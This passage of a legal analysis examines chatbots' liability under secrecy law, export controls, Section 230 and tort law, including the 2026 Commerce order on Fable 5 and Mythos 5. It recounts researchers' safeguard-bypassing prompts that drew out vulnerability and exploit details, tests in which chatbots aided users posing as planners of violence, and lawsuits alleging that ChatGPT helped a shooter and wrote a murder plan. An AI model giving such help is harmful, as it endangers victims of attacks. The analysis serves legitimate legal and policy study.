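| Public text only | Probably nothing | Possibly an injunction, and prosecution if it had reason to expect harm | Whether a combination of public facts can be Restricted Data |
| A leaked file, unknowingly | Little, until it learns of the leak | The same as above, with a clearer case that the data is restricted | Whether weights that memorised a secret count as keeping it |
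| Secret files, knowingly | Obtaining, keeping and disclosing secrets | All of these, under two laws | How far the First Amendment protects a company that trains on leaks |

The Heine ruling supports a company that trained its model only on public text, provided the secret is a non-nuclear one. The company never had a secret to pass on, and the government can't classify a private company's synthesis of public facts just because it matches a classified report. Only the Atomic Energy Act poses much of a threat. Oddly, this means the company is safe if its chatbot reconstructs a secret war plan but not if it reconstructs part of a nuclear bomb design.

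A company that unknowingly trained its model on leaked secrets initially has a good defence under the Espionage Act, because the main offences require wilful conduct. The defence weakens once somebody tells the company what its model has memorised. The Act also punishes anyone who, without authority, wilfully keeps national defence information instead of handing it to an official entitled to receive it. A stolen folder can easily be handed over, but it is unclear what handing over would mean for a secret mixed into billions of parameters. Blocking the answers at once and leaving the secret out of the next model would at least show good faith, but no court has said whether that would be enough.

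It is also unclear when a developer has trained on secrets "unknowingly." Some leaked government documents have been on the web for more than a decade, and anyone who trains a model on a large part of the web can guess that the training data includes some of them. Suspecting this is very different from knowing that a particular file is secret, and courts have not said how specific the knowledge must be. If a general suspicion were enough, nearly every large developer would be at risk, which is a good reason to doubt that a court would accept that standard.

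The company that deliberately trained on stolen secrets has the weakest position. Prosecutors could charge it for obtaining and keeping the files even if its chatbot never revealed them. The company might argue that the government hardly ever prosecutes newspapers for publishing leaked secrets, but receiving secrets from a leaker does not guarantee safety. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose defence information. Because he pleaded guilty, no appeals court ruled on whether the First Amendment protected him. A company that fed the whole collection to a model would also struggle to claim, as a newspaper can, that it chose which secrets to release because the public needed to know them.

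A company can also train on secrets lawfully, as the Pentagon's plan would allow, but it would still be responsible for protecting the files. Under the Espionage Act, someone who lawfully holds defence information can commit a crime by losing it through gross negligence, even without intending to leak it. If the files included Restricted Data, the contractors' offence would also apply to anyone at the company who knowingly gave the data to an unauthorised person. An engineer who copied the trained weights to an ordinary server might face charges under either law, and a court would then have to decide whether the weights contained the secrets.

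## Do export controls cover what a chatbot tells a foreign user?

Export controls cover much more weapons information than secrecy law does. A private company may need a US government licence to send even unclassified drawings abroad, and emailing a drawing can count as an export, just as shipping a machine does. Nobody wrote these rules with chatbots in mind, but they may apply when a chatbot run from California writes technical instructions for a user in another country.

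### Two sets of rules

The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence articles such as missiles and warships. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), such as some machine tools and laboratory equipment. Restricted Data has its own rules.

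Both regimes also cover information. The ITAR call this technical data, which eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines mainly as information "required" to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defence article. The definition excludes general principles that schools and universities commonly teach. A chatbot can therefore explain to anyone how radar works, but its developer might need a licence before the chatbot gives a foreign user the details required to build a particular military radar. The EAR use the word "technology" for information required to develop, produce or use the goods they control.

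An export usually means sending something out of the country, but releasing controlled information to a foreign person inside the United States also counts. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a release can be a spoken or written exchange, or an inspection that reveals the information. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons.

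The EAR and the ITAR differ on which country a deemed export goes to. Suppose an engineer working in Boston was once an Iranian citizen and is now a Canadian one. Under the EAR, telling her something controlled is an export to Canada, her most recent country of citizenship. Under the ITAR text on CustomsMobile, it is an export to every country where she has ever held citizenship, including Iran. A company that wanted its chatbot to follow both sets of rules would need to know every citizenship each user has held.

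Both regimes exempt published information, since there is little point in controlling what anyone can read in a library. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the EAR do not apply to unclassified technology that the public can get "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", such as through open subscriptions, libraries, conferences and public websites. The few exceptions include computer files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm, which stay controlled even after someone posts them online.

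The ITAR exemption for information in the "public domain" is narrower because it depends on how the information was released. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* reproduces the list of qualifying channels, which includes bookshops, public libraries and patents but not posting on a website.

| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Defence articles | Mainly dual-use goods |
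| Who runs them | State Department | Commerce Department |
| Where a deemed export goes | Every country where the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency | The most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency |
| Published information | Exempt if it came out through a listed channel | Exempt if the public can get it and freely pass it on |

### Search results and new answers

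A search result easily fits the EAR exemption for published information. The search engine links to a page that anyone can open, and any extract it shows comes from that page. Whoever put the page online has already published the information.

A chatbot's answer is harder to categorize, because it may match no existing page. If a controlled machine needs ten settings, and ten public web pages each give a different one, a search engine can find all ten pages. If a chatbot lists the ten settings together, each one is still published, and the EAR exemption has no equivalent of the rule that lets officials classify a collection of harmless facts. But the list may also reveal that the ten settings belong together, which no single page does. And if only nine settings are public and the chatbot works out the tenth, the tenth is not published.

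Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives three reasons why the exemptions may not protect a chatbot's answer. A model can synthesise controlled information that appears in none of its sources. Some of its training text may have been made public in a way that satisfies the EAR but not the ITAR. And a reply is not a publication, even if anyone can use the chatbot, because only one user receives it.

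The privacy of a chatbot's reply matters only when the reply contains something new. If a chatbot repeats a paragraph from a public website, the information is still available to everyone, and the EAR exemption depends on that availability, not on how a particular reader got it. The argument that the exemption doesn't cover chatbot replies therefore depends mostly on replies that synthesize new information.

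Developers can't easily tell which answers are new in this sense. They would have to compare an answer with everything ever published, including books that are not online, to know whether the exemption applies.

### Who would be the exporter?

Just Security reports that the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several categories of defence article, without trying to get round the safeguards. An expert who used to decide for the State Department whether goods fell under the ITAR helped to judge the answers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

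Just Security acknowledges that this is only a proof of concept. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were accurate. The article also does not explain how the testers checked that the information was not already in the public domain, and the legal result could change if it was. But if even a few of the judgements were right, chatbots have been producing controlled information for users whose nationality nobody checked.

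The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item abroad. Just Security argues that for a hosted chatbot this is the company that develops and runs it. The foreign user is the recipient and so can't also be the exporter. The company decides who gets access and which safeguards to use, even though it doesn't choose each answer. This seems the best reading of the existing rules, though it makes the company responsible for sending answers it has never seen. Just Security leaves aside open-weight models, which someone with no connection to the developer may be running.

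If a server in Virginia generates controlled instructions and nobody reads them, nothing has been released, because no foreign person has learned anything. Sending the instructions to a user in Germany is an export in the ordinary sense, because they leave the country. If the user is a German student in Ohio, the company has exported them only if the reply counts as a release. It very probably does, since the EAR's definition of a release includes written exchanges. Although the student is writing to a machine, she gets the same information as if an engineer had written to her.

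Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government can fine a company that made an honest mistake or didn't know a violation had happened. According to Just Security, a company does not automatically escape liability because a user tricked its chatbot into answering. For criminal penalties, prosecutors have to show that the violation was wilful.

Strict liability is hard on a company that can't tell when it is breaking the rules. An expert may need hours to decide whether one document is controlled. The answer also depends on who receives the document. A transfer that needs no licence for a Canadian in Canada may need one for a South African in the United States, and the law may forbid it for a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about their nationality and hide their location. A developer could block every subject that the rules cover, but these include so much of aerospace,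 computing and manufacturing that the chatbot would be far less useful to engineers.

Just Security therefore recommends that the State and Commerce Departments issue guidance focused on the most sensitive technologies. Companies would face strict standards for those and looser ones for ordinary dual-use subjects, and would get incentives to build good internal controls. The government would also consider whether foreign models can already give the same answers, since restricting only American chatbots would send users elsewhere. These proposals are sensible, but a company still could not tell from guidance about sensitive subjects whether a particular answer was new. A rule that protected companies with reasonable safeguards from fines for occasional mistakes would solve more of the problem.

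Developers face a similar risk with their own employees. Foreign employees often use models before anyone has added safeguards, and giving one of them an answer containing controlled information could be a deemed export. Universities and defence contractors already manage this kind of risk with technology control plans, which combine staff screening, training, restricted access and records of who used what. A company can follow such a plan for a few thousand employees whose citizenship it knows, but could hardly do so for hundreds of millions of customers.

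### Training on controlled data

The exemptions for public information are much easier to rule out when a model has learned from unpublished material than when it has learned from public text. If an aircraft manufacturer trains a model on its own unpublished drawings of a military engine, and the model repeats part of a drawing, it reveals information that was never public.

The company may break the rules before anybody asks the model a question. If a foreign engineer can read the drawings while preparing the data, the company has released the drawings to that engineer. Sending the drawings to a data centre abroad is normally an export too. The EAR make an exception for unclassified data that stays encrypted from sender to recipient, which helps a company store files on foreign servers. But a company generally has to decrypt the drawings to train on them, so it can't rely on encryption alone.

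The manufacturer would also find it harder to claim ignorance than a developer that trained on the public web, which may not know that its chatbot can produce controlled information. The manufacturer knows what is in its own drawings, and a prosecutor could use that knowledge to argue that it wilfully gave foreign users access.

It is unclear whether the trained weights are technical data, just as it is unclear whether they can be Restricted Data. The case that they are technical data is again stronger if the model has memorised a drawing. A cautious company would treat the weights like the drawings and let only authorised people use the model, or it would have the model look up the drawings instead of training on them.

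### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the government applied export controls to two whole models. The reported reason was their ability to find and exploit software flaws, not the biological abilities that Anthropic had assessed in the same models.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of the researchers' report.

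Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

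The letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second was an EAR provision that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence because an item might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. According to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, an export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first power before.

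Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. It called the weakness narrow and argued that if the government required every developer to recall products over such findings, nearly all new releases would stop.

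The government described the weakness as far more serious. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that officials had acted only after Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. There was also a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. However, Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that the report had a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue.

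More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether other public models had the same abilities and whether the Commerce Department had followed the notice procedure that the 2018 Act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

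On June 26, Commerce partly eased its restrictions, letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. The model with weaker safeguards therefore came back first, for a small group, while the public still had no access to Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards.

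On June 30, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order had lasted 18 days. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

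Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and faster warnings about weaknesses. It also reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all the models it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

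This is an argument about marginal risk. If Anthropic's tests were sound, removing Fable 5 kept little from an attacker, who could have used a Chinese model instead. Hoefer gives the best reply, arguing that nobody can recall an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof of new danger may act too late. That could justify a short pause while officials check the evidence, but it is a weaker reason to continue the ban once they know other models can do the same thing.

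### Did Commerce have the power?

Export controls have long covered information and software as well as physical goods. Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that a leading AI model is the kind of dual-use technology they exist to govern. On this view, if officials thought foreign users could unlock dangerous abilities, it was prudent to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. Rozenshtein (2026) also found the legal framework plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, though he wrote before the letter was public and doubted that using a model remotely is an export.

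That doubt became the critics' main objection. A Fable 5 user receives replies, but the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that giving someone remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the bureau's website in late June. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

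Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology does not release it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The government might point to distillation, in which a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But if the possibility of recovering source code does not make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why distillation should make every conversation with a chatbot one.

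The EAR control a software key, which unlocks a program, in the same way as the program itself, so a lawyer for the government might compare a Claude account to a key. However, a software key normally lets somebody run a program they have, whereas a Claude account only lets them send questions to a program that Anthropic runs.

The order was also broader than the grounds for it. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere, including close allies. And although technology has to relate to other goods or software, the letter did not identify which ones the models were needed to develop, produce or use. (The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before today's kind of AI model existed.)

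The critics have the better argument about access. BIS's advice was consistent for years, companies built their businesses on it, and Commerce changed its position in a letter to one company without a public rule. The old advice might not have decided a lawsuit, though, because BIS's rules limit how far companies may rely on its advisory opinions. The government has a stronger case for controlling the model weights, particularly if a foreign employee can copy them.

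### Whole models and single answers

The episode showed that Commerce can get a leading model withdrawn worldwide within hours, but it did not establish that the law allows this. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing, and Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion filed its case, so a court had little time or reason to rule. Ending the licence requirement was also not an admission that Commerce lacked the power to impose it.

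The order settled even less about individual answers, because it named two models but no kind of answer. Suppose that 1,000 people in France use a chatbot, 999 of them for recipes and one for controlled details of a missile part. All 1,000 conversations would need a licence under the government's apparent theory, but only the one about the missile part would need one under Just Security's.

The narrower theory is legally stronger. The old BIS opinions protect remote use when no technology is transferred, but an answer containing controlled technology is itself a transfer. Commerce could lose the argument about access to Fable 5 and still be right that a particular reply was an illegal export. Commerce would have to show that the information was required for a controlled item, that it was unpublished, and that it went to someone who needed a licence to receive it.

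### The EU exemption

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation has a very similar exemption for technology "in the public domain", meaning technology available without restrictions on passing it on. Copyright does not count as such a restriction, so the exemption should cover a chatbot that repeats facts from a copyrighted textbook. A chatbot that works out an unpublished detail raises the same problem as in the United States.

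The EU has no general deemed-export rule, though it separately controls some technical assistance to foreigners. A French chatbot's answer to a Brazilian student usually isn't an export if she asks from Paris, but it may be if she asks from Brazil. The EU regulation also treats making technology available electronically to people outside the EU as an export, so a company might break the rules by offering the technology before anyone has received it. This could make European rules on serving users abroad stricter than American ones. Military goods fall under each member state's own export laws, so companies based in France and Germany may face different rules for the same answer.

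## Who is legally responsible for a harmful answer?

Secrecy law and export controls would not apply to most dangerous answers, because those answers would contain neither government secrets nor controlled technical data. After an attack, prosecutors and victims would have to rely on general laws about crime, negligence and defective products. The outcome of a case would depend heavily on who wrote the harmful text and what they knew about the reader.

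### The user, the search company and the developer

A man who asks a search engine or a chatbot how to make a bomb, and later sets one off, is responsible for the attack whichever he used. Asking about explosives is not normally a crime in the United States, but prosecutors can use his questions to show that he planned the attack.

A search company has the strongest protection, because it only leads the user to a page that someone else wrote. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability as the "publisher or speaker" of information that another person provided. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) explains that if someone defames a person on Facebook, the poster is responsible, not Meta.

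The chatbot's developer is in a weaker position, because no other person wrote the answer. Section 230 protects a service only if it did not help create the content. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*, the statute treats anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information as its provider. The immunity also does not apply to federal criminal charges, so it matters mainly in civil suits and some state prosecutions.

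### Whose words are they?

To decide whether Section 230 protects a service, many courts ask whether it "materially contributed" to whatever makes the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes how they have applied this test. The housing site Roommates.com was immune for what users typed into an open text box, but not for search tools it had designed to filter listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. Google was immune when an extract in its search results wrongly linked a man to a case of indecency with a child, because its software had only removed spaces and changed the font. The website Accusearch, which sold confidential telephone records, was not immune because it had paid researchers to obtain them.

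Developers can argue that a chatbot resembles a search engine because it writes only when a user prompts it and draws on text that other people published. Two federal trial courts have found search engines immune from liability for their autocomplete suggestions, and a language model also works by predicting what comes next.

The opposing argument is that the model composes the answer, which may contain claims nobody has made before. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that a company loses its immunity if it contributes to creating the content. This seems the better reading. The user supplies the subject and perhaps some source material, but the model still writes the answer, just as a ghostwriter writes a client's speech.

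Two rulings from March 2026 support it. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who lost money after seeing fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread similar advertisements. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests one way to read *Bouck*: a company is immune for text its model copies, but not for new text its model writes.

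The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost anyway, because Seeborg ruled in June that if Meta had helped to write false statements about shares, a federal securities statute barred the state-law claims. A company that loses immunity has to answer the claim, but the plaintiff must still prove it.

An expert told Fortune (2025) that Section 230 "almost certainly" does not cover AI-generated content, and noted that the chatbot company Character.AI had not used it as a defence. However, OpenAI has reportedly raised it in a suit over a teenager's death.

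### The summary above the links

AI summaries in search are the hardest case, because one page can show both an extract Google copied and a paragraph its model wrote. The Congressional Research Service quotes scholars who place AI products on a spectrum from "a retrieval search engine" to "a creative engine". A search summary falls somewhere between the two, and its position can change with each query.

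In June 2026 a court in Munich held Google liable for summaries that had falsely connected two publishing companies with fraud. Google argued that the content was not its own, but the judges found that the summaries did more than list links (ASIS International, 2026). They rejected the defence that users could check the summaries themselves, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities", according to *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). The ruling can't settle the meaning of Section 230, an American statute that does not apply in Germany. The court's view of who wrote the text could still influence American judges.

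Similar American suits are at an early stage. *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman) describes a pending case in which Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that Google showed customers a summary falsely stating that the state's attorney general had sued the company. In July, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue his suit over false accusations generated by Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, according to Claims Journal (2026). The judge did not decide whether Google had defamed him.

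An older suit against Microsoft is more relevant to weapons information. The plaintiff alleged that a Bing summary had mixed facts about him with facts about a man with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. If so, each fact could have been true of one of the men, and the harm came entirely from combining them. A weapons plan assembled from harmless pages could be harmful in the same way. If a search company's model assembled the plan, the company arguably contributed the harmful part. It would then be immune from liability for the links on the page but not for the summary above them.

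These cases are only about authorship. Defamation law applies to false statements, and weapons instructions are most dangerous when they are accurate, so a victim would need a different legal claim.

### The crime of teaching someone to make a bomb

One federal law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), deals directly with weapons instructions. It prohibits teaching or distributing information on making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction if the offender either intends that somebody will use the information to commit a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to do so (Congressional Research Service, *Bomb-Making Online*, 2003). The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

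The offence depends on this state of mind, and the statute has no exception for published information. A librarian who lends out a chemistry book commits no crime, but someone who photocopies a page from it for a friend they know is planning a bombing may well commit one. An abridged edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* adds that "distribution" probably includes sending information electronically. If the statute doesn't cover the help someone gave, prosecutors can often charge conspiracy or aiding and abetting instead.

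A chatbot user can break this law by passing the chatbot's instructions to an accomplice. The law is much harder to apply to the developer, which offers the same service to everybody and does not want anyone to build a bomb. The developer's best defence would be that it did not know what the user intended, but that defence is less certain if the user described the plan in the conversation.

It is harder to prove that a company knew about a message if only software read it. In *Bouck*, Meta said that an automated system had reviewed the fraudulent advertisements, and Seeborg refused to let the company plead ignorance when it had chosen to use software for the job. Goldman criticises him for dealing only superficially with the question of when a machine "knows" something. *Bouck* was also a civil case at an early stage. In a criminal trial, a judge would probably want evidence that a person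 at the company knew. If an employee reads a flagged conversation and the company lets it continue, the prosecution has a much better argument, but only about the answers that the chatbot gives afterwards.

### A murder manual and a social network

Courts have occasionally let victims sue over published instructions. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) involved a hired killer who followed a book called *Hit Man* when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. The publisher argued that the First Amendment protected the book. To get a quick ruling on that argument, it conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book and had helped this one. A federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment did not prevent the victims' families from suing for aiding and abetting murder. The publisher later settled, so no jury decided the case.

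Few defendants would make such a concession. The judges suggested that the First Amendment might protect a publisher who could foresee that some readers would misuse a book but did not intend to help them. An AI company that trains its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests has good evidence that it did not share an attacker's purpose.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court considered whether general-purpose services were liable for a terrorist attack. The family of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that they had aided the attack by letting the group use their platforms and recommending its posts. The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. The companies knew that the group used their services, but they treated it like any other user, and nothing connected their help to this particular attack. The Court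 also found no duty for communication companies to cut off customers they discover using a service illegally. It decided the case without relying on Section 230.

A chatbot's developer supplies the words, as Paladin did in its book, but without Paladin's admitted intent. Like Twitter, it serves everyone on the same terms, but a chatbot that answers an attacker's questions about a particular target is much more closely connected to the attack than a social network that carries propaganda. *Taamneh* therefore protects developers best when they did not know what the user was planning, and less well if staff had read the plan and let the chatbot continue to help.

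### Duty and foreseeability

Most victims sue for negligence, which does not require intent. They have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused the harm.

American law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers from criminals, but it makes exceptions for some relationships. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled that a psychotherapist who learns that a patient is dangerous must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. One suit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT became an attacker's counsellor and confidant, a role similar to a therapist's. But a therapist knows each patient and is trained to judge how dangerous they are, whereas OpenAI has a vast number of users and relies on software to select conversations for its staff to read.

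The law treats a company that adds to a danger differently from one that fails to prevent it. In *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg wrote that the plaintiffs did not have to show a special relationship, because they accused Meta of more than failing to act. Plaintiffs who say that a chatbot helped an attacker can use the same argument, but it is less useful to those who say that the company should have called the police.

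Developers can hardly claim that such misuse is unforeseeable in general. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, the man behind an explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT for guidance on explosives. But developers can know that a few users will be violent without being able to identify them. Many people ask about guns or past attacks out of curiosity or fear, or because they are writing a novel.

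### Is a chatbot a product?

Plaintiffs also sue under product liability because its strict form requires them to prove only that a product was defective, not that its maker was careless. Product liability covers products but not services, and courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

Courts have also been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court treated the physical book as a product, but not the information in it. A developer would argue that a chatbot's answers are not products either.

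In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed, including negligence and product liability, according to *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026). Conway was willing to treat the app as a product because the complaint was about how the company had designed it. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, although some scholars think it probably is. Her ruling assumed the allegations were true and decided only that the claims could go forward.

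A plaintiff in a weapons case could argue that the defect was a missing safeguard, not the text. Evidence that other companies had built a safer product would help. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as users planning violence and tested ten chatbots. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97% of them, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. A jury might take such differences as evidence that better safeguards were possible. But a chatbot that refuses more violent requests may also refuse more innocent ones, so refusal rates alone don't prove that the less cautious design was defective.

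OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in a group of suits that California's courts are handling together. National Law Review notes that this argument would decide the product liability claims if a court accepted it.

### The same facts were a search away

Companies often argue that the user could have found the same information elsewhere. An OpenAI spokesman told NBC that the facts ChatGPT gave a man accused of a mass shooting were available "broadly across public sources on the internet". Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends the company on similar grounds.

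In law, this is mainly an argument about causation. A plaintiff usually has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and some states ask instead whether the conduct was a substantial factor. Uplift trials are relevant to this question. Suppose that 10 people in 100 would succeed at some task with the web alone and 40 would succeed with a chatbot (both figures are invented). If the chatbot never makes anyone fail, 30 of those 40 successes depend on it, so it probably made the difference in any one of them. In general, if the risk ratio is R, the share that depends on the chatbot is:

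(R − 1) / R

The share exceeds one half when the ratio exceeds 2. Some American courts have used similar reasoning in suits over toxic chemicals, asking whether exposure more than doubled the plaintiff's risk of disease.

No single ratio would work for every case, because results in the published trials range from no measurable benefit to a fivefold one, depending on the task. An average is also weak evidence about a particular attacker. A chat log showing that someone was stuck for weeks and then succeeded after one answer would be much better evidence than any trial.

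The defence should therefore be strongest for simple attacks. People committed mass shootings long before chatbots existed, so the ratio for the information a shooter needs is probably close to 1. For a complicated weapon that few people could make with a search engine, the defence would be weak even if every separate fact were public. The current suits mostly concern shootings, the kind of attack where it is hardest to show that information from a chatbot made the difference.

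The defence that the facts were already available in a library also doesn't answer every claim. It doesn't help the company against a claim that its chatbot encouraged someone who was undecided, or that the company ignored a warning in a conversation the person had only with the chatbot.

### Suits and investigations so far

Searches in early December 2026 found no judgment holding a developer liable for helping an attacker. The cases consist of allegations, company replies and some early procedural rulings.

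Two people died in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The accused man has pleaded not guilty. State authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given him information about weapons and about when and where the campus was busy (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026, and a survivor filed a separate federal suit in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the widow's case, saying it could not have known what the man planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

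Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April. He said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* cites a state law under which anyone who aids or counsels a crime may be as guilty as the person who commits it. But Florida's courts normally require the helper to have intended the crime, and because a chatbot cannot be a defendant, prosecutors would have to show that the company had that intent. In September, Uthmeier said he would seek new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). That may be a sign that existing law does not clearly cover these companies.

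The state also filed a civil suit in June, accusing OpenAI of unfair and deceptive trade practices. Kveglis (2026) reports in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* that Uthmeier asked the judge on September 28 to stop the company from developing new models until it added safety measures. Such an order would affect every user of OpenAI's products, most of whom have nothing to do with the alleged harm.

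A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 raises the question of what a company should do when it has a warning that a user may be violent. An 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had earlier flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning" and banned it, according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). The company did not tell the police, and she opened a second account. It says that what it saw did not show "credible and imminent planning". By September, OpenAI faced 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

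If the province can prove that allegation, OpenAI could not argue that nobody at the company knew. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the company had a duty to report her and that the police would have prevented the shooting. OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If the court agrees, the first important decision in these cases may come from a Canadian judge applying Canadian law.

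Other suits concern single killings. Seeborg refused to pause one about a murder-suicide while related suits continued in California's state courts. According to Daily Journal, he reasoned that a company may know different things about the risk that users will harm themselves and the risk that they will harm others. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" to kill him. If that is true, OpenAI could not easily argue that she would have found the same plan with a search engine.

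### State laws and the exception for public information

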